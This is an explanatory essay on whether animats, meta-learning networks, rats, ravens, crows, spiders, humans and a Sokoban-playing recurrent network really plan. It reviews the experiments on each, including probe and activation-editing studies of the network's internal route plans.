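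The genes never came to set all the switches. Once an organism had only a few left to learn, it set them correctly within a few tries, so selection hardly favoured fixing them from birth. If planning evolved this way, it could well be a mixture, with genes supplying much of the machinery and experience completing it.

The Baldwin effect requires an organism that can already recognise the good network when it finds it, and a landscape that is hard to climb without learning. Hinton and Nowlan accept that the effect is of little interest to biologists who think natural landscapes already have gentle slopes. Planning may have some of these slopes. For example, a successor representation on its own helps a rat when its food moves, and adding replay helps it further when a door is locked.

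### Building a bridge

In *Neuroevolution of Agents Capable of Reactive and Deliberative Behaviours* (2007), Robinson, Ellis and Channon evolved *animats*, or simulated animals, on a task that seems to require planning. The animats live on a 20-by-20 grid and have to reach a reward on the far side of a river. Water and traps kill them. They can pick up stones, and a stone dropped into the river turns that cell into solid ground, so crossing a river two cells wide takes two stones. They get no reward for picking up a stone or for building half a bridge.

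An animat with only a fixed attraction to the reward goes into the water, and one that also avoids water stays on the bank forever. To succeed, the animat has to turn away from the reward, fetch a stone, carry it to the river, put it down in the right place and then go back for another.

Robinson and colleagues gave each animat two networks. The *decision network* receives the contents of the animat's current cell and whether the animat is carrying a stone. It determines whether each kind of object is attractive, repellent or neutral to the animat, and when the animat picks up or puts down a stone. The *route network* has one unit for each cell of the grid. Activity spreads outward from attractive objects through neighbouring cells, weakening as it goes, and repellent objects block it. The animat always steps to the neighbouring cell with the most activity.

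The route network's weights were fixed in advance, so evolution only had to find the weights of the decision network. It failed at first, because when the animats faced only a river two cells wide, all 250 scored zero and selection could not favour any of them. Robinson and colleagues then added two easier maps, one with a finished bridge and one with a river a single cell wide.

With these maps, evolution succeeded in all 15 runs. A run counted as a success when 80 per cent of the animats tested could solve every map. The map with a finished bridge took about 5,700 tournaments on average, each a contest between three animats. The widest river took about 99,000, ranging from 13,000 to almost 438,000.

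For most of that time, the animats solved only the easy map. Then chance produced one that could build a bridge, and its descendants quickly took over. Robinson and colleagues suspect that the intermediate steps did harm, because an animat that began to pick up stones could lose its ability to avoid traps. The easier maps gave evolution a place to start, but improvement from there wasn't gradual.

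### Does the bridge-builder search?

The evolved solution is simple. An animat with empty hands is attracted to stones and avoids water. Once it picks up a stone, it is attracted to the reward and ignores water, so it walks to the river and puts the stone down. Its hands are now empty, so the cycle starts again. Once the bridge is complete, activity from the reward spreads across it and draws the animat over.

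At each stage, the animat reacts to what it is carrying and standing on. Nothing in it represents the fact that a stone makes water safe to cross. Robinson and colleagues say that the animats have no advance information about the effects of their actions, so they can't explicitly search through those effects. The task requires a sequence of subgoals, but the animat doesn't have to form the sequence in advance, because finishing one stage triggers the next.

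If anything here resembles search, it is the route network. Stanton and Channon, in *Incremental Neuroevolution of Reactive and Deliberative 3D Agents*, describe it as generating routes "without explicitly searching over possible paths". But activity spreads outward through the network one cell at a time, much as in a breadth-first search. The animat then compares up to eight neighbouring cells, using values that depend on what lies beyond them. Under the definitions used here, this is deliberation with some look-ahead, which the designers built in.

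This also explains the animats' most impressive performance, which came when Robinson and colleagues moved a wall of traps into the path of an animat halfway across a wide river. The animat immediately began building in a new direction. Its decision network used the same few rules as before, and only the spread of activity across the grid had changed, although to an onlooker this looks like a change of plan.

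Jolley and Channon, in *Evolving Robust, Deliberate Motion Planning With a Shallow Convolutional Neural Network*, let evolution work on the route network as well. Theirs has only nine adjustable weights. These form a small filter that combines each cell's activity with its neighbours', and the network applies the same filter across the whole grid 50 times before each move. They ran each version of the experiment 100 times:

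| What evolved | Adjustable weights | Successful runs | Average generations when successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision network only | 44 | 100% | 44 |
| Route network only | 9 | 100% | 846 |
| Both together | 53 | 44% | 674 |

So evolution can find a working way to spread activity, at least when designers have already arranged the units as a map, linked each unit to its neighbours and set the number of repetitions, leaving evolution only nine numbers to find.

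The fall to 44 per cent is a mild case of Hinton and Nowlan's problem. Jolley and Channon explain that a decision network gets little useful feedback without a working route network, and that a route network can't be judged without sensible decisions. When designers supply either part, the other evolves reliably.

Harder versions of the task lowered the success rate further. Stanton and Channon kept the ready-made route network but gave the animats four-legged bodies in a simulated physical world, so the animats also had to evolve a way to walk. By the end of the experiment, 13 of the 20 populations could sometimes cross a river four cells wide, but only four did so in at least a fifth of their attempts.

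In *Discovering and Maintaining Behaviours Inaccessible to Incremental Genetic Evolution*, Borg, Channon and Day removed the stones from the final map, so the animats instead had to make a sort of raft by placing two rare objects together on the water. Evolution alone never solved this version, but populations whose members could imitate one another did. Borg and colleagues randomly changed two weights in each newborn's network without changing its genes, so some animats behaved in ways that their genes didn't specify. When one of these behaviours helped, others could copy it. As in Hinton and Nowlan's simulation, learning let the population reach a solution that small genetic changes couldn't reach, but here the solution could survive by imitation without any genes for it.

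### Networks that learn to learn

Gradient descent might produce a planner by training a network that keeps learning after its weights are frozen. In *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* (2018), Jane Wang and colleagues trained recurrent networks on families of related tasks, giving each network its last action and reward as inputs. After this model-free training, they froze the weights and gave the networks new tasks from the same families.

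The networks still improved with experience. Their internal activity carried a record of what had happened so far, and training had shaped the weights to make good use of it. The slow training had produced a second, faster learning process inside the network. Jensen and colleagues' maze agent works the same way, but it also imagines routes.

The inner process doesn't have to resemble the outer one. Wang and colleagues tested whether it was also model-free using the *two-step task*, which Nathaniel Daw and colleagues had introduced in 2011 to distinguish model-free from model-based learning in people.

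A hypothetical passenger chooses between a red bus and a blue bus every morning. The red bus goes to the market on 80 per cent of days and to the harbour on the rest. The blue bus does the opposite. At any given time, one place offers a reward on 90 per cent of visits and the other on 10 per cent, and these rates occasionally swap without warning.

One morning the red bus makes its unusual trip to the harbour, and the passenger finds a reward there. A simple model-free learner credits the red bus and takes it again. A model-based learner concludes that the harbour is the place to be and switches to the blue bus, which usually goes there. The two kinds of learner differ only after unusual trips:

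| Last trip | Simple model-free learner | Model-based learner |
|---|---|---|
| Usual destination, reward | Same bus | Same bus |
| Usual destination, no reward | Other bus | Other bus |
| Unusual destination, reward | Same bus | Other bus |
| Unusual destination, no reward | Other bus | Same bus |

Real choices are noisier than these two patterns. Daw and colleagues found that people showed a mixture of the two. Wang and colleagues' network showed the model-based pattern, even though they trained it with a model-free method.

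### Four rules that pass the test

Thomas Akam, Rui Costa and Peter Dayan objected in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (2015) that a learner can produce the model-based pattern without planning. The passenger needs only four rules:

- After a reward at the market, take the red bus.
- After a reward at the harbour, take the blue bus.
- After no reward at the market, take the blue bus.
- After no reward at the harbour, take the red bus.

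These rules match the model-based column exactly. Someone who follows them doesn't have to know where either bus usually goes or imagine a trip. An ordinary model-free learner can discover them if it treats yesterday's result as part of today's situation. It then learns which bus tends to be the better choice in each of the four situations.

The rules also work well. If we ignore the occasional swap, they earn a reward on about 69 per cent of days. A passenger who always knew which place was better would get 74 per cent, and one who chose at random would get 50. The rules work because a single result is strong evidence of which place is better when the chances are 90 and 10 per cent. If the chances were 60 and 40 per cent, the rules would earn a reward on only 51 per cent of days.

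Akam, Costa and Dayan were especially concerned about versions of the task for animals, which often involve long training and a sharp contrast between the two places. Both features make such rules easier to learn. The researchers also described a more capable habit, in which the learner uses several past results to track which place is currently better and has a fixed response for each case. This learner holds a belief about the world, but it still doesn't work out where each bus would take it.

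The objection fully applies to a recurrent network. Its internal activity carries the record of recent results that such habits require, and training gives it many chances to learn a response to each result. If the buses keep the same usual destinations throughout training, the network never has to represent those destinations separately from its responses.

Swapping the buses' usual destinations would be a harder test. A passenger who plans can adjust as soon as they learn of the swap, while one who follows the four rules will head for the wrong place whenever the last result pointed to the right one. But if such swaps are common in training, a network could learn eight rules, four for each arrangement, and keep track of which set applies, so the test is informative only if the learner has not had the chance to practise the swap.

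## Do animals that appear to plan search through futures?

For almost a century, psychologists have trained animals on a task and then changed it to find out whether the animals had learned anything beyond the responses that earned them food.

### New food, blocked paths and spoiled pellets

In 1930 Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik published two influential experiments. In the one on *latent learning*, hungry rats went through a maze of fourteen T-junctions once a day. Rats that found food at the end every day made fewer and fewer wrong turns, while rats that never found any improved only a little. A third group first found food on the eleventh day, and a day later these rats made about as few errors as the ones that had found food all along. They had learned the layout without a food reward, which a learner that only strengthens rewarded turns can't do.

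The other experiment tested detours, with three paths to the food. The shortest ran straight to it, a longer one looped off to the side and rejoined the straight path partway, and the longest stayed separate until near the end. The rats came to prefer the straight path, and the loop if the straight path was blocked near the start. Tolman and Honzik then blocked the straight path beyond the point where the loop rejoined it. A rat that tried its habits in order of preference would turn back and take the loop, which led to the same block. Most of the rats took the longest path instead.

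The detour is a harder test than latent learning. A rat with a successor representation, a stored table of which places tend to follow which, would pass the latent learning test because it only has to add the food to its list of rewards. It would fail the detour test at first because its table would still list the loop as a way to the food. However, Tolman and Honzik's maze had raised runways without walls, so the rats may have been able to see that the loop no longer led to the food.

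*Devaluation* tests whether an animal stops working for a food it no longer wants. In the early 1980s, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for food pellets. They then let the rats eat the pellets away from the lever and gave them an injection that made them ill. When the rats returned to the lever, they pressed it less, even though they received no pellets during the test and so could not learn anything new about the result of pressing. They must have used what they knew about which food the lever produced. A model-free rat would have pressed as often as before, because nothing bad had ever followed a press. Adams also found that rats with much longer training kept pressing after the food was devalued, so practice had turned pressing into a habit.

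To pass a devaluation test, an animal must predict what one act leads to. It doesn't need to compare several acts or put them in sequence, and a successor representation would be enough.

### Rats at a fork

A rat at a fork in a maze sometimes stops and turns its head from one arm to the other. Psychologists in the 1930s called this *vicarious trial and error* because they guessed that the rat was trying out the arms in its head. *What Behavioral Abilities Emerged at Key Milestones in Human Brain Evolution?*, a review of animal behaviour and brain evolution, reports that this happens early in learning, when the outcomes are nearly equal, and when the rewards have changed. It fades once a simple routine works, such as always turning left at a certain cue.

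The neuroscientist David Redish reviewed the evidence from brain recordings in *Vicarious trial and error* (2016). Much of it comes from *place cells*, neurons in the hippocampus that each fire mainly when a rat is in a particular spot. By recording many of them at once, researchers can estimate which place the cells represent at each moment. This is usually the rat's own position. Redish and Adam Johnson found that when a rat paused at a fork, the represented place moved ahead of the animal, down one arm and then the other. The cells represented one path at a time, unlike a breadth-first search, which advances along all paths together.

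This looks like a rat proposing candidates. The rat may also be weighing them, because neurons in the ventral striatum, a region involved in reward, show signs of evaluation during these pauses.

Bett, Allison and colleagues (2012), in *The neural substrates of deliberative decision making*, found that damage to the hippocampus made rats less accurate in a task where the rewarded place kept changing. Healthy rats hesitated more before they had found the reward than afterwards, but rats with the damage did not. However, a rat with a damaged hippocampus may simply forget where it has been. In some experiments such damage increased hesitation, while temporarily shutting down part of the prefrontal cortex reduced both hesitation and the forward sequences. The hesitation therefore probably starts outside the hippocampus.

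### Sequences that run to a goal

*Hippocampal place cell sequences depict future paths to remembered goals* (Pfeiffer and Foster, 2013) provides the best evidence linking these sequences to later movement. Four rats searched for liquid chocolate in a two-metre by two-metre arena with 36 small wells. In each trial, a rat had to find chocolate in an unpredictable well, then return to a "home" well that stayed the same all day and changed the next. The unpredictable well never repeated during the first 19 trials of each day, so each of those trips home began at a new well and ended at that day's goal.

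Pfeiffer and Foster recorded between 103 and 250 neurons at a time. While a rat stood still, its place cells sometimes fired in a burst lasting about a tenth of a second. Between 25 and 44 per cent of these bursts traced a smooth path across the arena. The sessions produced 2,028 of these paths in total, from 40 centimetres to 2 metres long. When the rat was away from the home well, more paths ended there than at any other well.

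Pfeiffer and Foster measured the angle between the path represented by each sequence of brain activity and the path the rat then walked, at increasing distances from the rat. They did not score each sequence as a hit or a miss, so there is no percentage of correct predictions. For rats away from home, the angles clustered around zero. They were much more spread out when the sequences were compared with the path the rat had just taken. The match with the later path held during the first 19 trials, and also when the rat was about to go somewhere other than home. The sequences fitted the rat's later path better than the direction it was facing, so they did not just represent whatever lay in front of it.

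This is good evidence of look-ahead but weaker evidence of planning. The arena had no internal walls, so the best way home was roughly a straight line, which the rat could find without comparing routes. Pfeiffer and Foster say it remains unknown whether rats can use the sequences to work out the best path around barriers.

### What happens when researchers interrupt them

Most of the sequences in the arena coincided with *sharp-wave ripples*, brief high-frequency bursts in the hippocampus that a computer can detect as they begin. In 2012, Shantanu Jadhav and colleagues used this detection to cut the ripples short with a small electrical pulse while rats ran on a W-shaped track. From the middle arm, a rat had to go to the outer arm it had not just visited. Interrupting the ripples caused more mistakes in that choice than giving the same pulses slightly later. The rats could still return from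 an outer arm to the middle, which requires the same response every time.

The result is consistent with planning, but the task also requires the animal to remember the last arm it visited. On another interpretation, the sequences help an animal learn or remember but don't directly contribute to its next choice. Similar sequences run backwards after a reward and also occur during sleep, when the animal has nothing to choose. Interrupting ripples during sleep impairs learning. In 2021, Anna Gillespie and colleagues reported that in a maze with many arms, the sequences mostly represented places where the rat had found food before or had not been for a while, and did not predict where it went next.

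Pfeiffer and Foster themselves suggest that the sequences might work through learning, by strengthening the connections between places on the route and the right actions. The rat would then use these connections one place at a time as it walked. If a rat updates them by replay just before it moves, it is learning and planning in the same operation. One theory holds that the brain replays whichever memory would most improve later choices, whether those choices are seconds or hours away.

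Interrupting every ripple can't distinguish these accounts, because it removes both memories and plans. A more informative experiment would block only the sequences that run down the left arm, just before the choice, and test whether the rat becomes more likely to go right.

### Ravens with stones and bottle caps

For animals other than laboratory rats, the evidence is mostly behavioural. Kabadayi and Osvath (2017), in *Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering*, tested five hand-raised ravens on two tasks that wild ravens don't normally face. In one, a bird had to drop a stone into a box to release food. In the other, it had to trade a bottle cap to a person for food. Each bird first learned what the stone or bottle cap was for, and that some other objects were useless.

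The test separated choosing from using. With the box or the trading partner out of sight, a raven chose from a tray that held the useful object and three useless ones. Fifteen minutes later, the box or the person appeared. A later version stretched the wait to 17 hours. In two more, the tray also held a small piece of food, which the bird could eat at once if it gave up the object. These are the ravens' choices:

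| Wait before use | Food on the tray? | Took the stone | Took the token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | No | 50 of 56 | 143 of 144 |
| 17 hours | No | 17 of 18 | 24 of 24 |
| 15 minutes | Yes | 31 of 42 | 41 of 56 |
| None | Yes | 42 of 42 | 56 of 56 |

The ravens usually went on to use what they took. After the 17-hour wait, they succeeded in 89 per cent of stone trials and 96 per cent of token trials. (One bird invented a way to open the box without the stone and dropped out of the later stone tests.)

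Kabadayi and Osvath concluded that ravens plan about as well as apes. They stressed that every bird chose the useful object in its first trial of each task, before the test could have taught it a habit. They also argued that a bird that simply liked the stone would take it equally often however long the wait. The ravens resisted the snack more reliably when there was no wait, so they seemed to take the wait into account.

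### A simulated raven without foresight

Johan Lind, who studies animal behaviour at Stockholm University, tried to reproduce these results with a learner that can't imagine anything. Lind (2018), in *What can associative learning do for planning?*, gives the simulated raven two kinds of memory. One stores a value *v* for doing a given act in a given situation, such as picking up a stone that lies on a tray. The other stores a value *w* for each object or situation itself. After each act, both move part of the way towards the value of whatever came next:

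Δv = α(u′ + w′ − v)

Δw = α(u′ + w′ − w)

Here u′ is the inborn value of what came next, such as food, and w′ is the value it has acquired through learning. The learning rate α is 0.2. The second memory lets value spread to earlier steps. Food makes the box valuable, and the box can then reward the act that came before it, picking up the stone. Animal trainers rely on this when they teach a rabbit that a click means food and then use the click alone as a reward.

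A simplified calculation shows how much value the bird could learn to place on picking up each object through training alone. Lind sets the value of the good food at 6 and the starting value of every act at 1. The calculation also assumes that the other values start at 0 and that the bird completes the whole sequence correctly each time in training. Picking up the stone is worth about 3.1 after 8 rounds, and picking up the token is worth almost 6 after 35. Five unrewarded tries lower the value of picking up a useless object to 0.33.

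In the model, the probability of each act is proportional to e^v. Ignoring the small penalties that Lind attaches to acts, a bird would take the stone on about 85 per cent of its first tests and the token on 99 per cent. The chance that every bird got its first trial right in both tasks would be roughly even, so the perfect first trials are weak evidence of foresight.

The simulated raven can also handle the 17-hour wait without keeping the coming trade in mind, because the values are long-term memories. When Lind removed the second memory, the simulated birds never learned to prefer the useful objects and took the snack more and more often.

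Lind also explains the perfect scores in Kabadayi and Osvath's final test without assuming that the birds had any sense of time. This test had no wait, so food followed almost immediately whenever a bird chose correctly. The birds had also had the most practice by then.

The model doesn't match all the results. Its simulated birds did worse with the stone than the real birds, which Lind attributes partly to the real birds' rich experience with people and objects. The simulated birds also had almost no chance of taking the snack instead of the token, whereas the real ones did so in 15 of 56 trials when they had to wait. Lind concludes only that the experiments can't rule out associative learning. The model assumes that the birds already had everyday skills such as holding objects, and that each object has one stored value, whatever box the bird expects to meet.

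### Which experiment would separate them?

We can test that last assumption by giving an animal several tools, each of which has earned it food with a different box, and letting it see which box is coming. A learner with one value per tool will favour the same tool every time, while an animal that anticipates the box should change tools when the box changes.

Even young children can fail a test like this. In a 2018 experiment, children saw a problem and later chose between two objects. Both objects had been rewarding before, but only one would solve the problem. Children under five chose at random, although they remembered the problem.

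In *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use* (2020), Boeckle, Schiestl and colleagues gave crows the harder choice. The team included Alex Taylor and Thomas Suddendorf, who had criticised the raven study, and researchers who were more inclined to credit animals with planning. They registered the design in advance. The crows learned to use a stick with a tube, a stone with a platform and a hook with a dispenser. They also practised the sequence with the tube, in which they saw the baited apparatus, waited five minutes, chose an object, and waited another ten minutes for access.

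In the test, the crow saw either the platform or the dispenser, neither of which it had seen before in this sequence. It then chose between all three tools, a ball and a piece of apple. Four of the nine crows completed the training, and three of those passed the test, with 9, 7 and 7 correct choices out of 10. The fourth made 3 correct choices, and guessing would give 2. A bird that stored one value per tool should have kept choosing the stick, which had earned the most food in the practice trials.

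The result counts against Lind's model as it stands, but a slightly more complex habit could still explain it. A crow might remember which apparatus it saw and follow a response it learned for each in training, such as "after the platform, take the stone". It would need to remember the apparatus for five minutes, but it wouldn't need to imagine itself using the tool. Boeckle and colleagues accept that they can't completely exclude associative learning.

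One proposed test is to remove or destroy the apparatus in front of the crow before it chooses. A crow that follows the stored rule will still take the stone, while one that predicts what the stone will achieve should take the food on the tray. The food would have to be more tempting than the apple, which the crows ignored throughout the original test.

Osvath and Kabadayi defended their interpretation of the raven results in 2018, and in *A theory stuck in evolutionary and historical time* (2019) they complained that a new theory of how animals deal with time had misdescribed those results. De Mahy and colleagues (2021) commented on the crow study in "New test, old problems", and *New Caledonian crows' planning behaviour* is a reply to that comment. Results with other birds are mixed too. According to the review *Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?*, scrub-jays hid food in places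 where they had learned to expect no breakfast, but Canada jays did not.

Even if the crows anticipate the apparatus, the test requires only one prediction about one tool. It doesn't show that they form sequences of actions and compare the outcomes.

### A spider that looks before it climbs

*Portia* is a genus of jumping spiders that hunt other spiders, often by roundabout routes. Their brains are about the size of a pinhead and probably have fewer than a million neurons.

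In experiments that Michael Tarsitano and Robert Jackson published in 1997, a *Portia* spider on a raised platform could see prey and two routes of poles and wires, only one of which led to the prey. To reach either route, the spider had to climb down to the floor, where it could no longer see the prey. The spiders chose the correct route significantly more often than the wrong one, even when they first had to walk away from the prey or past the start of the wrong route.

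So the spider chooses a route before it sets off and remembers something about the choice, but it may not have to imagine the journey. When Tarsitano and Richard Andrew later tracked the spiders' gaze, they found that it followed horizontal parts of a route and turned back at gaps. A spider with this habit looks more at the complete route, and can then head for the part it has looked at most.

This is a search of a kind, since the spider inspects two routes and acts on the result. Its eyes trace the routes much as the courier's finger traces a map. Because the spider can look at the routes themselves, its small brain doesn't have to store a model of them or keep many possibilities in memory. For the same reason, the method should fail if the spider has to combine parts of a route that it saw on different occasions.

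### How people plan

Researchers can give people much harder problems, then fit computer models to their choices. *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning* (Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, 2026) reviews the results. In most of these models, people explore a *decision tree*, whose branches are the possible actions and the situations they lead to. The tree soon has too many branches for anyone to check them all.

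People look several steps ahead and simplify their planning in fairly consistent ways. In one experiment, participants traced a path through rows of disks that scrolled down a screen, earning more for larger disks. When the task got harder, they looked fewer steps ahead or changed how often they recalculated, rather than making each calculation less precise.

In another task, people moved through a network of states where each move gained or lost them money. The best route sometimes began with a large loss. People followed several branches in their heads but *pruned* the ones that looked unpromising, meaning they stopped considering anything further along them. Pruning saves effort, but it can make people miss a route that would have repaid the early loss.

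Kuperwajs and colleagues describe a model of how people play four-in-a-row on a board of 4 by 9 squares, where the first three moves alone can be played in 42,840 ways. The model scores positions by simple features, such as three pieces in a row with room for a fourth. It extends whichever line of play currently looks best and drops moves with low scores. It also overlooks some features at random, to reproduce human mistakes. Fits of the model to real games indicate that experienced players search deeper than beginners and overlook fewer features.

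Chess players seem to choose when to search. An analysis of 12.5 million online games found that players spent longer on positions where deeper calculation would improve their move more, and that this tendency was greater in stronger players. But psychologists still disagree about how much of a master's strength comes from searching deeper and how much from recognising patterns.

People's mixed choices in the two-step task suggest that they rely on habit to varying degrees. A model called *plan-until-habit* combines planning and habit within a single decision. It searches forward for a few steps, then uses a stored value for the situation it has reached. For example, a courier could trace three streets on the map and judge each junction at the end by past experience. With three choices at each junction, that means checking only 27 sequences. The model reproduces the findings that people search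 less deeply under time pressure and rely more on habit as they practise.

Brain recordings partly support the idea of step-by-step simulation. Researchers have found rapid sequences of activity in both people and rats, with 40 to 200 milliseconds between steps. They have also found a slower process that takes about 800 milliseconds per step, which may be closer to what planning feels like. Kuperwajs and colleagues consider it an open question whether the fast and slow sequences do different jobs.

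### Learning to think from other people

People's ability to plan may come partly from their culture, as well as from their genes and private experience. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes argues in *Cognitive Gadgets* (2018) that several distinctively human ways of thinking are products of culture, which children acquire from the people around them. She compares them to reading. Writing is too recent for humans to have evolved a genetic capacity for reading, yet years of teaching give readers fast, specialised mental mechanisms for it. Heyes thinks that imitation, language and the ability to work out what others are thinking develop in a similar way. On her account, genes supply a more modest starting point, including strong general-purpose learning, a sociable temperament and a tendency to attend to faces and voices.

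In 2020, Heyes and colleagues extended the argument to *metacognition*, or thinking about one's own thinking. They proposed that people learn from others how to recognise and report their own confidence. This matters for deliberation because someone who recognises that they are unsure of their first answer has a reason to stop and consider another.

Much of the criticism concerns what infants can do before anyone could have taught them. Heyes relies on a 2016 study of 106 babies that found no sign that newborns imitate gestures. Andrew Meltzoff and others replied that the study's method was flawed and that its own data showed babies copying an adult who stuck out their tongue. Critics also object that genes can specifically prepare people for a skill that still has to be taught. This possibility is illustrated by Hinton and Nowlan's simulation, in which genes that made a useful skill easier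 to learn spread through the population. Heyes answers that cultural skills usually change too fast for genes to keep up.

The proposal is more plausible for techniques of planning than for planning itself. If rats use hippocampal sequences to choose a route, mammals could plan to some extent long before human culture existed. But people can teach one another techniques such as listing the options, working backwards from a deadline or checking an opponent's best reply. Planning continues to develop from childhood into adulthood, but children's brains mature during the same years they receive most of their teaching. Comparing people of the same age who were taught differently as children would help separate the two influences.

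## Does a network trained on Sokoban plan?

Researchers can record a few hundred of a rat's neurons at a time, but they can't yet erase one imagined route while leaving the others alone. In an artificial network, they can read and change any internal value. They have done this in unusual detail with a small network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes.

### The puzzle

The player stands on a grid of floor and wall squares and has to get every box onto a target. Walking into a box pushes it one square, as long as the next square is free. The player can't pull a box or push two at once, so a box in a corner stays there for good, and a box in a narrow corridor can cut off part of the board. A single push can make a level impossible to solve, sometimes long before this becomes obvious.

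On Kirsh's account, reactions alone shouldn't be enough for Sokoban, because following a local cue, such as the nearest target, can make a level unsolvable. Joseph Culberson proved in 1997 that Sokoban on boards of any size is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Programs can generate an endless supply of new levels, so a network can't rely on memorised solutions.

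### A network with no model and no search

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues at DeepMind (2019) trained a recurrent network on 900,000 Sokoban levels, each with four boxes and an area of 8 by 8 squares inside the outer wall. They used model-free reinforcement learning and gave the network neither a model of the game nor a search procedure. The network received 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for pushing a box onto a target. It lost 1 point for pushing a box off a target and a small amount for every move.

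The network's designers gave it a memory with the same shape as the board. Each of its three layers keeps 32 numbers for every square and updates them using the numbers for that square and its neighbours. The network runs through all three layers three times before each move, which allows nine layers of calculation in sequence. It also carries the numbers over to the next move, so a calculation can continue for much of the game.

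After a billion moves of training, the network solved 99 per cent of new levels. It did better than several networks whose designers had built in some of the structure of planning:

| Network | New levels solved |
|---|---|
| Recurrent, with a board-shaped memory | 99% |
| Deep network with no memory between moves | 96% |
| Network that imagines moves using a learned model | 84% |
| Recurrent, without a board-shaped memory | 74% |
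| Network shaped like a search tree | 57% |

Guez and colleagues then held the player still for up to ten steps at the start of each level. The network received no new information during this time, but its success rate on harder levels rose by about 5 per cent. A recurrent network without the board-shaped memory did not improve with the delay.

"An Investigation of Model-Free Planning" counts a system as planning to the extent that it copes with new situations, learns from limited data and makes good use of extra time. These behaviours are a reasonable measure of skill, but by themselves they can't distinguish a network that uses an internal model of the puzzle from one that has learned excellent rules of thumb.

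### Looking for arrows on the board

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) set three conditions for planning: the network must form plans, it must evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and the plans must influence its actions. They trained their own network of the same design, which solved 97 per cent of new levels, and examined its internal workings.

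The researchers guessed that a plan would look like arrows drawn on the board. For each square, they recorded the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. They recorded "never" for either event if it would not happen again. Because these labels depend on later moves, the researchers could fill them in only after watching each game to the end.

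They then trained probes to read these answers from the network's memory. A probe takes the 32 numbers for one square, written as a list *g*, and computes a score for each possible answer *k*:

score = w_k · g

Here w_k is a list of 32 weights for that answer. The probe multiplies each number by its weight, adds up the products, and picks the answer with the highest score. It is much too simple to solve a Sokoban level, and it uses only the numbers for one square. If it correctly predicts where a box will go, the network must already have done most of the computation needed for that prediction.

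In the second layer, the probes for box pushes reached F1 scores of 0.91 to 0.93 for the four directions. An F1 score is 1 only if a probe finds every case and has no false positives. Probes given the contents of the square itself, instead of the network's memory, scored between 0 and 0.31. Probes also given the eight surrounding squares scored only about 0.4.

Bush and colleagues found less support for another hypothesis, that the network represents its plan as a list of future moves. They used probes to predict each of the player's next ten moves. These probes could use a whole layer of the network, but they did only slightly better than probes that used the board instead. The network's plan therefore seems to be more like a route marked on the board than a list of moves.

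### Plans that grow and change

When Bush and colleagues held the player still for five steps, the arrows matched the rest of the game more accurately after almost every round of calculation. Several paths grew at once, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, until they met.

Some early paths were impossible. In one level, the arrows first led a box through a corridor with a bend, although the player couldn't have got behind the box to push it round the corner. A few rounds later, a longer route had replaced those arrows. In other levels, two boxes first had paths to the same target, and then one path switched to a different target. The researchers designed these levels to make the arrows easy to follow, so the examples don't show how often such corrections happen in ordinary play.

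Another experiment tested whether the network needs more time when the important consequence of a move is further away. Each level had one box beside a target at the mouth of a corridor, and another box and target at the far end. Pushing the near box onto the near target was a tempting first move, but it permanently blocked the corridor. To solve at least half the levels, the network needed no extra time steps when the corridor was two squares long, two when it was ten squares long, and three when it was fourteen. If extra time only averaged out noisy guesses, there would be little reason for the number of extra steps to rise with distance.

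The network also gains computing time by making extra moves. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) noticed that the player sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, even though every move carries a penalty. They collected 13,702 of these circles, and most began within the first five moves. The arrows for the boxes were less accurate at the start of a circle (F1 score of 0.51) than at the same point in other games (0.68). The arrows then improved about 60 per cent faster during the circle than elsewhere.

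Two experiments confirmed that most of the circles were a way of gaining time. Forcing the network to stand still for the first six steps removed about three-quarters of the early circles. When Taufeeque and colleagues trained networks that could stand still for a smaller penalty than walking, the networks stood still more and walked in circles less. Jensen and colleagues' maze agent also learned when to stop and think, but its designers had given it a separate action for imagining a route, whereas the Sokoban network learned to use ordinary moves to gain time.

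### Editing the arrows

A probe can find information that a network never uses, so Bush and colleagues also edited the arrows. They added a probe's weights to the network's memory for a square:

g′ = g + w_k

This moves the 32 numbers towards whatever the probe reads as, say, "left".

Researchers built 200 levels in which the player could take a short or a long path to the boxes, and 200 in which a box could take a short or a long route to its target. Without edits, the network chose the short route. The researchers then edited its activations to mark the squares of the short route "never" and put an arrow at the start of the long route. They counted an edit as successful only if the network then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they made edits of similar size using the weights of untrained probes.

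| Edit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Untrained probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send the player the long way | 95% | 90% | 99% | 28–34% |
| Send the box the long way | 56% | 73% | 81% | 4–32% |

These edits cover the whole short route and continue from move to move, so they come close to steering the player by hand. For a more informative test, Bush and colleagues returned to levels with a corridor that the player must not block, none of which their network could solve without extra time. They added just one arrow, which had the player walking into the corridor. When they did this in the second layer, the network often behaved as an inner search should, pushing the near box out of the way and solving the level even though the edit contained nothing about where that box should go.

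Taufeeque and colleagues edited single arrows in much harder levels, with less success. The box went in the new direction 49 per cent of the time. Many of the failed edits would have jammed the box against a wall. When the researchers tried all three alternative directions, at least one worked without jamming the box in 82 per cent of cases.

Editing the arrows for the player's own path had the intended effect only 7 per cent of the time, though the probe could read them fairly well, with an F1 score of 0.72. So a probe can read a plan easily even where editing it does almost nothing. Later work on the same network suggested that this is because the player's arrows matter only while the player isn't pushing a box.

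Bush and colleagues also saved a copy of their network after every million moves for the first 50 million moves of training. The copies whose arrows were easier to read gained more from five extra steps of thinking. The correlation was strong, but it is weaker evidence than the edits because many abilities improve together early in training.

### How a path gets longer

Probes and edits show that the network has a plan, but not how it makes one. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of the method by reading the network's weights.

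Across its three layers, the network keeps 96 numbers for each square. These form 96 *channels*, each a grid with one number for every square on the board. The researchers inspected all of them and found that 59, the *path channels*, represent future moves. One, for example, has high values on the squares from which the player will push a box to the right. Some path channels cover roughly the next ten moves and others cover later ones, so the network can represent two boxes crossing the same square in different directions at different times.

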